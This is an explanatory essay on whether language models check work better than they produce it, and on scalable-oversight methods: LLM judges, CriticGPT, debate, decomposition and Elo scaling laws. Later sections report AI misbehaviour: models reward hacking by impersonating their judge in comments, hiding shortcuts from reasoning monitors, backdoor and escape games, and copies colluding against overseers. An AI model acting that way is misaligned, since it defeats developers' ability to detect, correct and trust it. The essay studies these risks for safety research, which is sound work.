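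Production and checking must also be measured on a common scale. A model that answers 50% of questions correctly and gets 60% of yes-or-no verdicts right is only slightly better than chance at checking, since guessing would get half the verdicts right. Researchers therefore often measure how much the outputs improve when they keep only the ones the checker accepts.

### Two meanings of "gap"

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap between a producer *f* and a checker *g* as

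gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*(*ûg*)]) − *J*(*f*)

Here *J*(*f*) is the average quality of the producer's outputs, such as the share that are correct, and *ûg* is the score the checker gives each output. The function *w* turns scores into weights, such as 1 for every output above a threshold and 0 for the rest. The formula compares the average quality after this reweighting with the average before it. If *f* and *g* are the same model, it measures how much the model gains from checking itself.

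Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question and 60 are right. When it checks them, it accepts 54 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Of the 64 it accepts, 84% are right, so the gap is 24 percentage points. A model that was already right 99% of the time could gain at most one point, so Song and colleagues also calculate a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement. In this example, the relative gap is about 61%.

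Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) use the term "generation-verification gap" for nearly the opposite of Song's quantity, since their gap shrinks as the checker improves while Song's grows. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, they have a model answer each question many times. Their gap is the share of questions that get at least one right answer minus the share for which the checker picks a right one.

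### What models gain from checking themselves

Song and colleagues had models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each problem and then judge their own answers. On maths problems, using these judgements to select answers either didn't change the smallest models' accuracy or lowered it. With the more reliable ways of asking for a judgement, the relative gain in accuracy from this selection grew steadily with the computation used to train the model.

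Results for other tasks were less predictable. These are the figures for three sizes of one model, Qwen-2, measured in billions of parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training:

| Size | Trivia answers right | Gain from self-checking | Sudokus right | Gain from self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
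| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

Sudoku is a standard example of a puzzle that is harder to solve than to check, and these were small four-by-four grids, yet only the largest models benefited. A short program can check a Sudoku perfectly, but a language model can't if it hasn't learned to go through the rows and columns reliably. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains the usual advantage of checking by comparing a solution to a path. The producer must find the whole path, while the checker only tests whether each step is valid. A model that can't test the steps loses that advantage.

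Song and colleagues also had models check their own answers, trained them on the ones they accepted, and repeated the process. The gain fell to almost nothing within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The models' answers also became less varied. Later versions were more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but less likely to solve it in many, perhaps because the models had been rejecting correct answers that they rarely produced.

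The trivia result seems to conflict with *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026). The researchers taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could produce it. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the old facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them faded more slowly.

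The same thing happens with real facts that a model has only partly learned. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When shown a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of the right scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. That averages 84%, about two-thirds of the way from guessing (50%) to perfect accuracy. If two friends disagreed about a score and one of them was right, and they asked the model about each score, it would accept only the right one 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. In the remaining cases, it would accept both or neither.

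Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers in their study, whereas Song's models judged wrong answers that they had written themselves and so already rated as likely. A model can therefore be useful for checking other people's facts even if it is useless for checking its own.

Recognition can also be harder to update than production. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one. The new training text didn't include any statement that the old answer was wrong. A model trained this way to assist a bookkeeper might quote this year's tax rate correctly and still approve an invoice that used last year's.

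### The generative AI paradox

In 2023 many researchers thought models were generally worse at checking than at producing. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that models, unlike people, can create impressive work without a matching ability to understand it. Its experiments with text and images supported this, although the results varied by task.

Later models are far better at checking answers than early ones. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges, including on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items in which one of two answers is objectively better. GPT-4o, released in 2024, agreed with the official verdict 66.7% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, agreed 96.4% of the time. This improvement shows that language models are not permanently poor at checking, but production improved over the same period, so the scores alone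 don't show whether models are now better at checking or producing.

### Knowing that something is wrong and saying what

A person who oversees a model usually needs to know where a mistake is, as well as whether there is one. If a model rejects a 40-page contract without pointing to a clause, whoever revises it still has to find the mistake.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to answer questions, judge whether an answer has flaws, and write critiques that describe a flaw. To measure the three abilities on one scale, they had a model write two answers to the same question. The generator score is the average quality of a single answer. The discriminator score is the quality of whichever answer the model judges less likely to be flawed. For the critique score, the model criticises both answers and people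 rate how serious each criticism is. The score is the quality of the answer with the less serious criticism.

Suppose a single answer is right 60% of the time, an answer chosen by verdict is right 70% of the time, and an answer chosen by critique is right 65% of the time. The generator–discriminator gap is then ten percentage points, and the generator–critique gap is five. The difference between them, also five points, is the critique–discriminator gap. It suggests that the model can detect some bad answers but cannot explain to a person what is wrong with them.

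The first two gaps were positive unless the models couldn't do the task at all. The third was positive for summarising texts and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle where the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. It was negative for addition and reading comprehension, where a critique can simply give the correct digit or answer. For summaries, this third gap was no smaller in larger models.

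A positive gap doesn't prove that a model has identified a flaw that it doesn't report. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might judge a summary by recognising the writing style of a labeller whose summaries are often poor, without identifying any specific flaw.

The critiques still helped people find flaws. Labellers wrote summaries with a subtle, deliberate flaw, and other labellers looked for problems. Those working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, while those who could read eight model-written critiques found it 45% of the time. The summary writers considered a similar share of the criticisms valid in both cases, 73% without help and 71% with it.

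### The same checker with fewer errors to find

Suppose a checker catches 95% of wrong outputs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. It examines 10,000 outputs from a producer that gets 20% wrong, then 10,000 from one that gets 1% wrong.

| | 20% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 2,000 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 1,900 | 95 |
| Errors missed | 100 | 5 |
| False alarms | 400 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 16% |

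The checker is equally good in both columns, but most of its flags in the second are false. Good outputs now outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so the 5% of good outputs it wrongly flags outnumber the bad ones it catches. If a person takes six minutes to look into each flag, finding an error takes about seven minutes with the mediocre producer and 37 with the better one. To keep 83% of its flags correct, the checker would have to cut its false alarms from 5% of good outputs to 0.2%.

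A company could instead discard every flagged output without reviewing it. With the mediocre producer, this would raise the share of correct outputs from 80% to 98.7%. With the better one, the share would rise from 99% to 99.95%, but the company would discard 495 good outputs to remove 95 bad ones. That could be worthwhile for medical prescriptions but wasteful for menu translations.

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a model judged whether 105 responses described something faithfully, and it called all of them faithful. It looked accurate because it agreed with the researchers on 102 responses, but it missed all three inaccurate ones.

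### Better producers make subtler mistakes

So far the example has assumed that the checker catches 95% of errors, whoever makes them. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger producers' errors are harder to catch. In the study, 15 models solved about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and logic, and each model then judged solutions from all 15 without seeing the right answers. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

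The comparison used only problems on which every producer had made mistakes, so harder problems can't easily explain the difference. The researchers found that weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while a strong model is more likely to overlook something early, such as a possible case, and then reason consistently from there. The 17% figure may be unusually low because the producer and the checker come from the same family, but nearly every checker was worse at detecting mistakes made by stronger producers.

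Stronger producers also made their correct solutions easier to recognise, which reduces false alarms. Suppose that in the 1% column above, the checker's false alarm rate falls from 5% to 1% while its detection rate falls from 95% to 17%. It now raises 99 false alarms and catches 17 errors. About 15% of its flags are right, almost the same as before, but it misses 83 of the 100 errors instead of 5.

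A better checker doesn't always solve this. Zhou and colleagues noticed that checkers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results. On hard problems, the checkers' own solutions are often wrong, so they reject correct ones. Errors in the checker's own solution appeared in 39% of the wrongful rejections on a set of hard problems. Stronger checkers did clearly better on problems of medium difficulty, but GPT-4o helped little more than a small open model when the problems were very hard or the producer was strong. Current checkers would do better on the same problems, but current producers also make fewer obvious slips, so detection rates may not have risen on the work people now give these models.

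The same results offer a way to save money, since a cheap model whose mistakes are easy to spot can be nearly as useful as an expensive one if its answers are checked. On fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points, but by only 2.5 when GPT-4o filtered the answers of both.

### Many weak checkers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to build a strong checker, called Weaver, out of 33 weaker ones. Some were language models told to judge answers, and others were reward models, which are trained to score answers. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four tests of maths, science and general knowledge.

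| How the final answer was chosen | Average share right |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common of the 100 answers | 72.2% |
| An existing self-verification method | 66.9% |
| Plain average of ten highly rated reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A perfect checker | 91.9% |

The self-verification method did slightly worse than accepting the first answer without checking it. Weaver reduced the gap, as Saad-Falcon defines it, to 4.2 points, compared with 19.7 points for choosing the most common answer.

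Weaver did so much better than a plain average because it gives reliable checkers more weight. It estimates their reliability mostly without an answer key, from how often they agree. Suppose half of the answers are right, and three checkers, A, B and C, are each as good at accepting right answers as at rejecting wrong ones. If A and B agree 82% of the time, but each agrees with C only 58% of the time, the figures fit accuracies of 90% for A and B and 60% for C. Weaver also uses marked answers, 1% of the total, to estimate how often the producer is right.

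This inference assumes that the checkers make their mistakes independently. If A and B had learned the same false facts, they would often agree on wrong answers, and the method would overestimate their accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each extra checker helped less, partly because checkers share biases on the hardest questions.

The perfect checker's score also somewhat overstates the producer's ability, because three of the four tests are multiple-choice and a model given 100 attempts will sometimes pick the right letter by luck.

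### Do two models miss the same errors?

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how far models share mistakes beyond what chance would produce. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they do so on 91% instead, they are halfway from 82% to 100%, which gives a score of 0.5. The study's measure, CAPA, works the same way but also accounts for which wrong answers each model favours and how strongly.

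Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Nine models acted as judges, marking other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was clearly better on a multiple-choice version of the test. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. A simple explanation is that a judge tends to accept an answer it would have given itself, including when that answer is wrong.

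*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer. But choosing a judge from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of leading judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for Google's Gemini models.

Suppose two judges are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of items. With a correlation of 0.42, both are wrong on about 2.2%, and the second judge repeats about 45% of the first one's mistakes instead of 5%. It still corrects more than half of them, so a second opinion is useful, but agreement between the two is much less reassuring than their individual accuracy suggests. The same study found that leading judges shared fewer errors with open models than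 with each other, so a weaker but different model may be a better second judge.

Some errors that models share may be faults in the human marks used as the answer key. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models made mistakes in the same places when marking work against written criteria. Its authors couldn't tell how much of this overlap came from similar training and how much from disagreement among the human raters or unwritten marking conventions. If two judges reject an essay because it fails the written criteria, but the raters accepted it because of an unwritten convention, the judges haven't necessarily made a mistake.

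### How far to trust a model judge

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts from their 21 judges. On MT-Bench, where people had said which of two chatbot replies they preferred, the best judges agreed with them about 85% of the time. The researchers argue that this figure overstates the judges' ability. They prefer Cohen's kappa, (*po* − *pe*) / (1 − *pe*), which corrects for chance agreement. Here *po* is the observed agreement and *pe* is the agreement expected by chance. The best judge scored only 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement.

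Correcting for chance agreement can't explain a drop that large, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if the two verdicts were equally common. The 85% leaves out pairs that people had called a tie, while the kappa probably includes them, so the judges may be fairly good at picking a clear winner but poor at recognising ties.

Consistency is another misleading sign of quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when shown the same pair of replies again, but both tended to favour a reply because of its position. A judge that always chose the first reply would be useless despite being consistent. Swapping the order of the replies and asking again reveals this bias. Most of the leading models had much less of it, and none of the 21 models showed more than a tiny preference for longer replies, which was a common fault in 2023.

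Models that judged answers well on one test didn't always do so on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth among the judges on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people's preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which measures how well a judge can tell which answer is correct.

### Answer keys, tools and rubrics

A checker's knowledge of the task can matter as much as its capability. *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes privileged information, which a checker can't work out for itself, from information that it could work out, such as a critique or a record of a program's run. The second kind saves the checker work and may prevent slips, but it adds no new facts about the task. An answer key does add facts, and a correct one can make a mediocre producer an excellent checker, as in the accounting test.

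Rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain, have much the same effect. *SecRespond* (2026) had models investigate computer break-ins, then compared marks from three model judges with those from a security expert using the same rubric. The marks differed by at most one point on 98% of 60 checkpoints, and the model judges were slightly stricter. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol sorted answers into three categories using fixed criteria and agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of them. It was a little more generous than the annotators to all four models it marked, and most generous to itself, by two percentage points, which is too small a difference to prove favouritism.

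As in the accounting test, people had already written down what to look for. The model judges and the security expert used the same rubric, so they could all have missed a problem that it left out.

Model judges agree less on more open-ended tasks. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of models for the German public sector, had three older models judge factual correctness. Their agreement score was 0.68 for answers to questions and 0.55 for summaries, and the usual minimum for acceptable agreement is 0.67. A summary contains many claims, and each judge has to decide which ones matter.

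Long documents are even harder for models to check. According to Ma, models are much better at checking a single claim against a given abstract than at finding the relevant evidence themselves, and when tested on finding errors in whole scientific manuscripts, they miss many and raise many false alarms. Tools can help a model with some of this work by letting it search a library catalogue for a cited book instead of relying on memory, or run a paper's code to check whether it produces the published figures. The model would still have to judge whether the book supports the claim and whether the figures answer the paper's research question.

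## Scalable oversight and the lessons of the three occupations

Someone who asks an AI system for original research can't look up whether the result is sound, and may know less about the subject than the system. Scalable oversight is meant to help that person judge the work anyway.

Jan Leike, who used to lead this research at OpenAI, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that "evaluation is easier than generation for a lot of tasks", including alignment research. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he proposed having AI produce most alignment research so that people could focus on evaluating it. He also expects AI to make evaluation easier by pointing out the kinds of flaws that Wentworth thinks people would miss.

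Leike wrote in January 2026 that alignment was still on "easy mode" because models "aren't really superhuman yet", according to Antoine Buteau's collection of Leike quotations. Researchers therefore have to simulate overseeing superhuman models, usually by having a non-expert or a weaker model judge a stronger model's work.

### CriticGPT and the planted bugs

The simplest kind of help is a critique. One model lists possible faults in another's answer, and a person decides which are real. Saunders and colleagues showed that critiques help people find flaws in summaries. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) then applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, to find mistakes in programs that ChatGPT had written.

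Contractors edited the programs to add subtle bugs and described each one as if they had found it in a code review. The researchers asked them to confirm that an existing AI critic missed the bug at least one time in three. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly. The planted bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for, as the weapon images that airports insert into X-rays do for screeners.

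CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per program. For ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred the model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated "flawless".

However, it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its critique caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms. They helped mainly by rejecting bad criticisms, which is easier than finding the bugs.

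The method worked less well without planted bugs. Contractors agreed less about the quality of critiques of unaltered programs, and training on those critiques produced worse critics. An overseer of more advanced AI would often have no list of known mistakes either.

### Two models argue before a judge

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question. They take turns arguing and rebutting, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner. In training, the winner receives the reward. The hope is that a false answer always gives the opponent something to attack, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

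The judge doesn't have to examine everything. In the dispute over the German contract, one debater could claim the translation is accurate and the other could point to the cancellation clause. The judge would then only need to check whether "if" should be "unless" there.

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on a toy problem. A program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59% to 89% when two debaters chose the pixels. In later studies, judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people, compared with 74% after "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, human judges were right 88% of the time after debates between language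 models, compared with 60% without help.

In all these experiments the debaters had evidence that the judge lacked, so debate may have helped the way a delivery record helps a clerk. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate in 2024 on tasks where the judge could see everything, debate no longer consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Consultancy is also easy to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier findings that judges agree more often with stronger consultants and become less accurate as a result.

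In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried to find out when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. In their version, one model solves a programming problem or a grid puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees with the solution. Neither has to defend an answer it would not have chosen. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct.

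Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. The benefit came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit. In the two pairings where debate did not beat consultancy, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. With only five pairings, the researchers treat their explanation for this difference as a hypothesis, and the pairings that benefited also involved the most capable models.

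In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the recent tests with people, recruiting 507 for five experiments about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The share of judges who chose the correct statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Consultancy produced no improvement. The gain from debate is encouraging, but the final accuracy was 7.6 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing.

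The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models started out far more accurate than the people, so they had less room to improve.

Judges who struggle to assess arguments may do better when the models cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered the accuracy of two stronger judges by about 3% each. One risk of cooperation is that two models that share a mistake will have no disagreement to resolve.

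### Breaking the work into parts

When no one can check the answer to a large question as a whole, a person can divide the question into smaller ones, have AI systems answer them, check those answers and combine them. In iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, developers then train a model to give the combined answer directly. That model helps answer the parts of a still larger question, and the process repeats.

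The people who check the parts will make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a related process in which a person questions a model over several rounds. The process's guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check incorrectly.

Dividing the work can also hide a problem that isn't in any one part. In the password example, the code that checked the expiry time and the code that saved the new password were both correct. The program was unsafe because nothing cancelled the link, and someone who reviewed each part separately could have approved them all.

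In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested decomposition on a small scale. They built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They tested it on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average human rater.

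The researchers then gave people only the 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker was least confident. The majority verdict of several raters was right on 71.3% of these sentences, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the human verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters could also see the AI's search results and quotations.

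Showing people more of the AI's work sometimes made their judgments worse. Individual raters who saw only the search results and quotations did better than unaided raters on sentences the AI had judged correctly (79.3% versus 71.3%) and no worse on those it had misjudged. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdicts reached up to 86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing raters two opposing write-ups, as in a short debate, neither helped nor misled them.

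Months of design work on such an assistant can also go out of date. By a later round, the raters had more practice and their unaided accuracy had risen to 82.7%. The quotations no longer measurably helped, and showing the raters the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

Another approach divides the checking among specialists instead of breaking the task into parts. A heart specialist who cannot diagnose a complicated case may still be able to rule out one of the possible answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy by combining many such partial judgments with a few complete ones.

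### When the overseer is much weaker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability grows. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If *E*H is the rating of the model that tries to escape oversight and *E*G is the rating of its overseer, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*H − *E*G)/400))

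An overseer rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins one game in eleven. But a model can be better at one role than another, so the researchers gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent in each of four games. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model whose general ability was 400 points higher than the overseer's.

| Game | What the stronger side tries to do | Overseer's estimated success rate |
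|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Pass as an innocent villager while eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Convince a judge of an assigned answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Hide a harmful function in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape a company's control in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge picking a side at random would succeed 50% of the time. More capable models made better judges without becoming more persuasive debaters, which is a more hopeful finding. In the backdoor game, more capable models wrote more working backdoors, but these were no harder to detect.

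The estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, and intermediate models help only when the overseer already has an advantage. Suppose a game favours overseers so much that one has an even chance against a model 400 points stronger. If skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, adding a model halfway between them gives each step a 76% chance of success, and both steps succeed 58% of the time. In a game that favours neither side, overseeing the stronger model directly succeeds 9% of the time, and adding the halfway model lowers this to 6%.

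These numbers aren't forecasts. The models behaved deceptively because the researchers told them to, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. Real failures at different steps may also be related, for example because a model that evades its overseer then approves its successor.

### What bookkeepers and translators could teach an overseer

A bank statement is useful to a bookkeeper because the company didn't write it. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a log that the surrounding program keeps and the agent can't edit. The agent's own summary of its actions is more like the company's ledger. In Jain's experiment, a program confirmed that the quotations came word for word from the web pages, which may be why the quotations were safer to show than the AI's reasoning.

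Overseers also need to keep their own judgements independent. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for evaluating documents, makes reviewers finish their own assessment before they see the AI's. In a study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who had all read the same AI critique of a conference paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to establish much, but they suggest that a shared critique can make reviewers' ratings more alike. Agreement among people who have read the same critique is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who haven't.

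Separation of duties also applies to AI oversight. Many companies don't let the clerk who adds a supplier to the system also approve that supplier's invoices. Similarly, an AI developer can stop a coding agent from changing the tests or deleting the logs, and this works even if the checker is no smarter than the agent.

Sampling doesn't always come naturally to people. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people overseeing an AI that graded exams mostly started regrading every paper, and only later suggested concentrating on unusual ones, such as those with full marks or none. Sampling could work well for an AI's ordinary mistakes, but it offers little protection against a rare disaster. If an agent takes a million actions and one of them is catastrophic, a random sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including it. An overseer would have to check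 every action of the most dangerous kinds, as a sensible company checks each of its largest invoices.

An agreed standard is the hardest thing for scalable oversight to copy from these occupations. Bookkeepers have one in double entry, and translators can at least agree that a translation that reverses a condition is wrong. Alignment researchers still disagree about which approaches are promising. If an AI system proposed a plan for controlling its successors, a judge would have no answer key to check it against, and waiting to see whether the plan worked could be dangerous.

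### Training against the checker

A dishonest bookkeeper can learn what the auditors overlook, but only slowly and at some risk. A model in training may make thousands of attempts, and the training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, including exploiting the checker's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, show how quickly a model can learn to exploit a weaker judge. They trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward and the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. The model had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete.

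In another version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and held up through much more training. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. This is better evidence for debate than a test of finished models, because it shows that debate held up under the training pressure that makes a checker unreliable.

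But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every time by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. It still learned to quibble over the wording of problems, although one version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. The word limit also kept it from fully explaining subtle errors. The researchers think debate training without such restrictions would probably lead models to manipulate the judge. They note that mathematics is an easier test than subjects where nobody can look up the answer.

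Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that an AI monitor detected reward hacking much better when it could read this reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. A developer might therefore be tempted to penalise any reasoning that mentions a shortcut.

But training that puts pressure on a model's reasoning can teach it to stop mentioning shortcuts it still takes. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's October 2026 safety report, which analysed one training run of this kind. During training, the model used terms related to shortcuts 61% less often, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, the model was taking about four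 times as many unmentioned ones by the end.

This run was small and not part of any released model. But in a comparable run where Google had hidden the reasoning from the training process, mentions of shortcuts continued at about the same rate, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused them to stop in the first run. An employer who punished bookkeepers for writing "I can't explain this difference" would get fewer such notes, but not necessarily fewer unexplained differences.

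A model's written reasoning can become misleading even when nobody penalises its contents. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. This happened when training included a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely than earlier models to cheat on complex tasks. How reassuring this is depends on whether the tests would detect cheating that a model had learned to hide.

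### Copies without a licence to lose

An organisation that doubts one reviser can ask another, who will have trained elsewhere and have different blind spots. A second copy of a model has the same blind spots, and even leading models from different companies share many errors. This may help explain why Carro and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when groups of people judged a debate and the researchers weighted their votes, but that no method of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy, even with more judges.

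Copies could also cooperate against the overseer. Debate relies on each side exposing the other's mistakes, but two debaters that both wanted to deceive the judge could leave a flaw unmentioned. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it.

Unlike an auditor, a model has no fees or licence to lose. Developers can retrain or withdraw it, but only for failures that somebody detects, so poor oversight weakens that threat.

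The comparison also leaves out some advantages that developers have over employers. A developer can give a model the same job a hundred times, plant errors in its work without damaging anyone's trust, and hide one copy's answer from another. An employer can't have a bookkeeper redo last month's accounts with no memory of the first attempt to see whether the result changes.

### Good and bad news for oversight

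If checking is inherently harder to automate than producing, the outlook for scalable oversight is poor. Models would keep getting better at work that neither people nor AI critics could judge. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising errors, and such critics would be hard to build. The outlook would be better if checking were hard mainly because information was missing, since overseers could require better records and make models show their evidence.

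If people still did the checking mainly because someone has to be answerable, that would be better news for scalable oversight. Machines might then already be able to do much of the checking, with the law slowing their adoption. But making someone liable doesn't show an overseer whether a model's research is sound, and a company could mistake a signature for evidence that somebody had checked.

If cost is the obstacle, more money and better tools can help. Developers could pay for more expert reviewers, or use a single critique, which gave most of debate's benefit and costs less than a full debate. But a developer that checks less can release its models sooner, while other people bear part of the harm. Regulators could change that by requiring checks or by making developers pay for more of the damage.

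The view that machines simply take the easy checks first gives reason for hope about any task where someone can state precisely what counts as correct. Machine-checked proofs already let people rely on millions of lines that nobody has read. But the checks left until last could include whether a model is honest about its aims, which may matter more than all the others. People who check AI systems may also have less time to adjust than bookkeepers, who had decades between the first adding machines and automatic invoice matching, because AI developers often release a more capable model within months.
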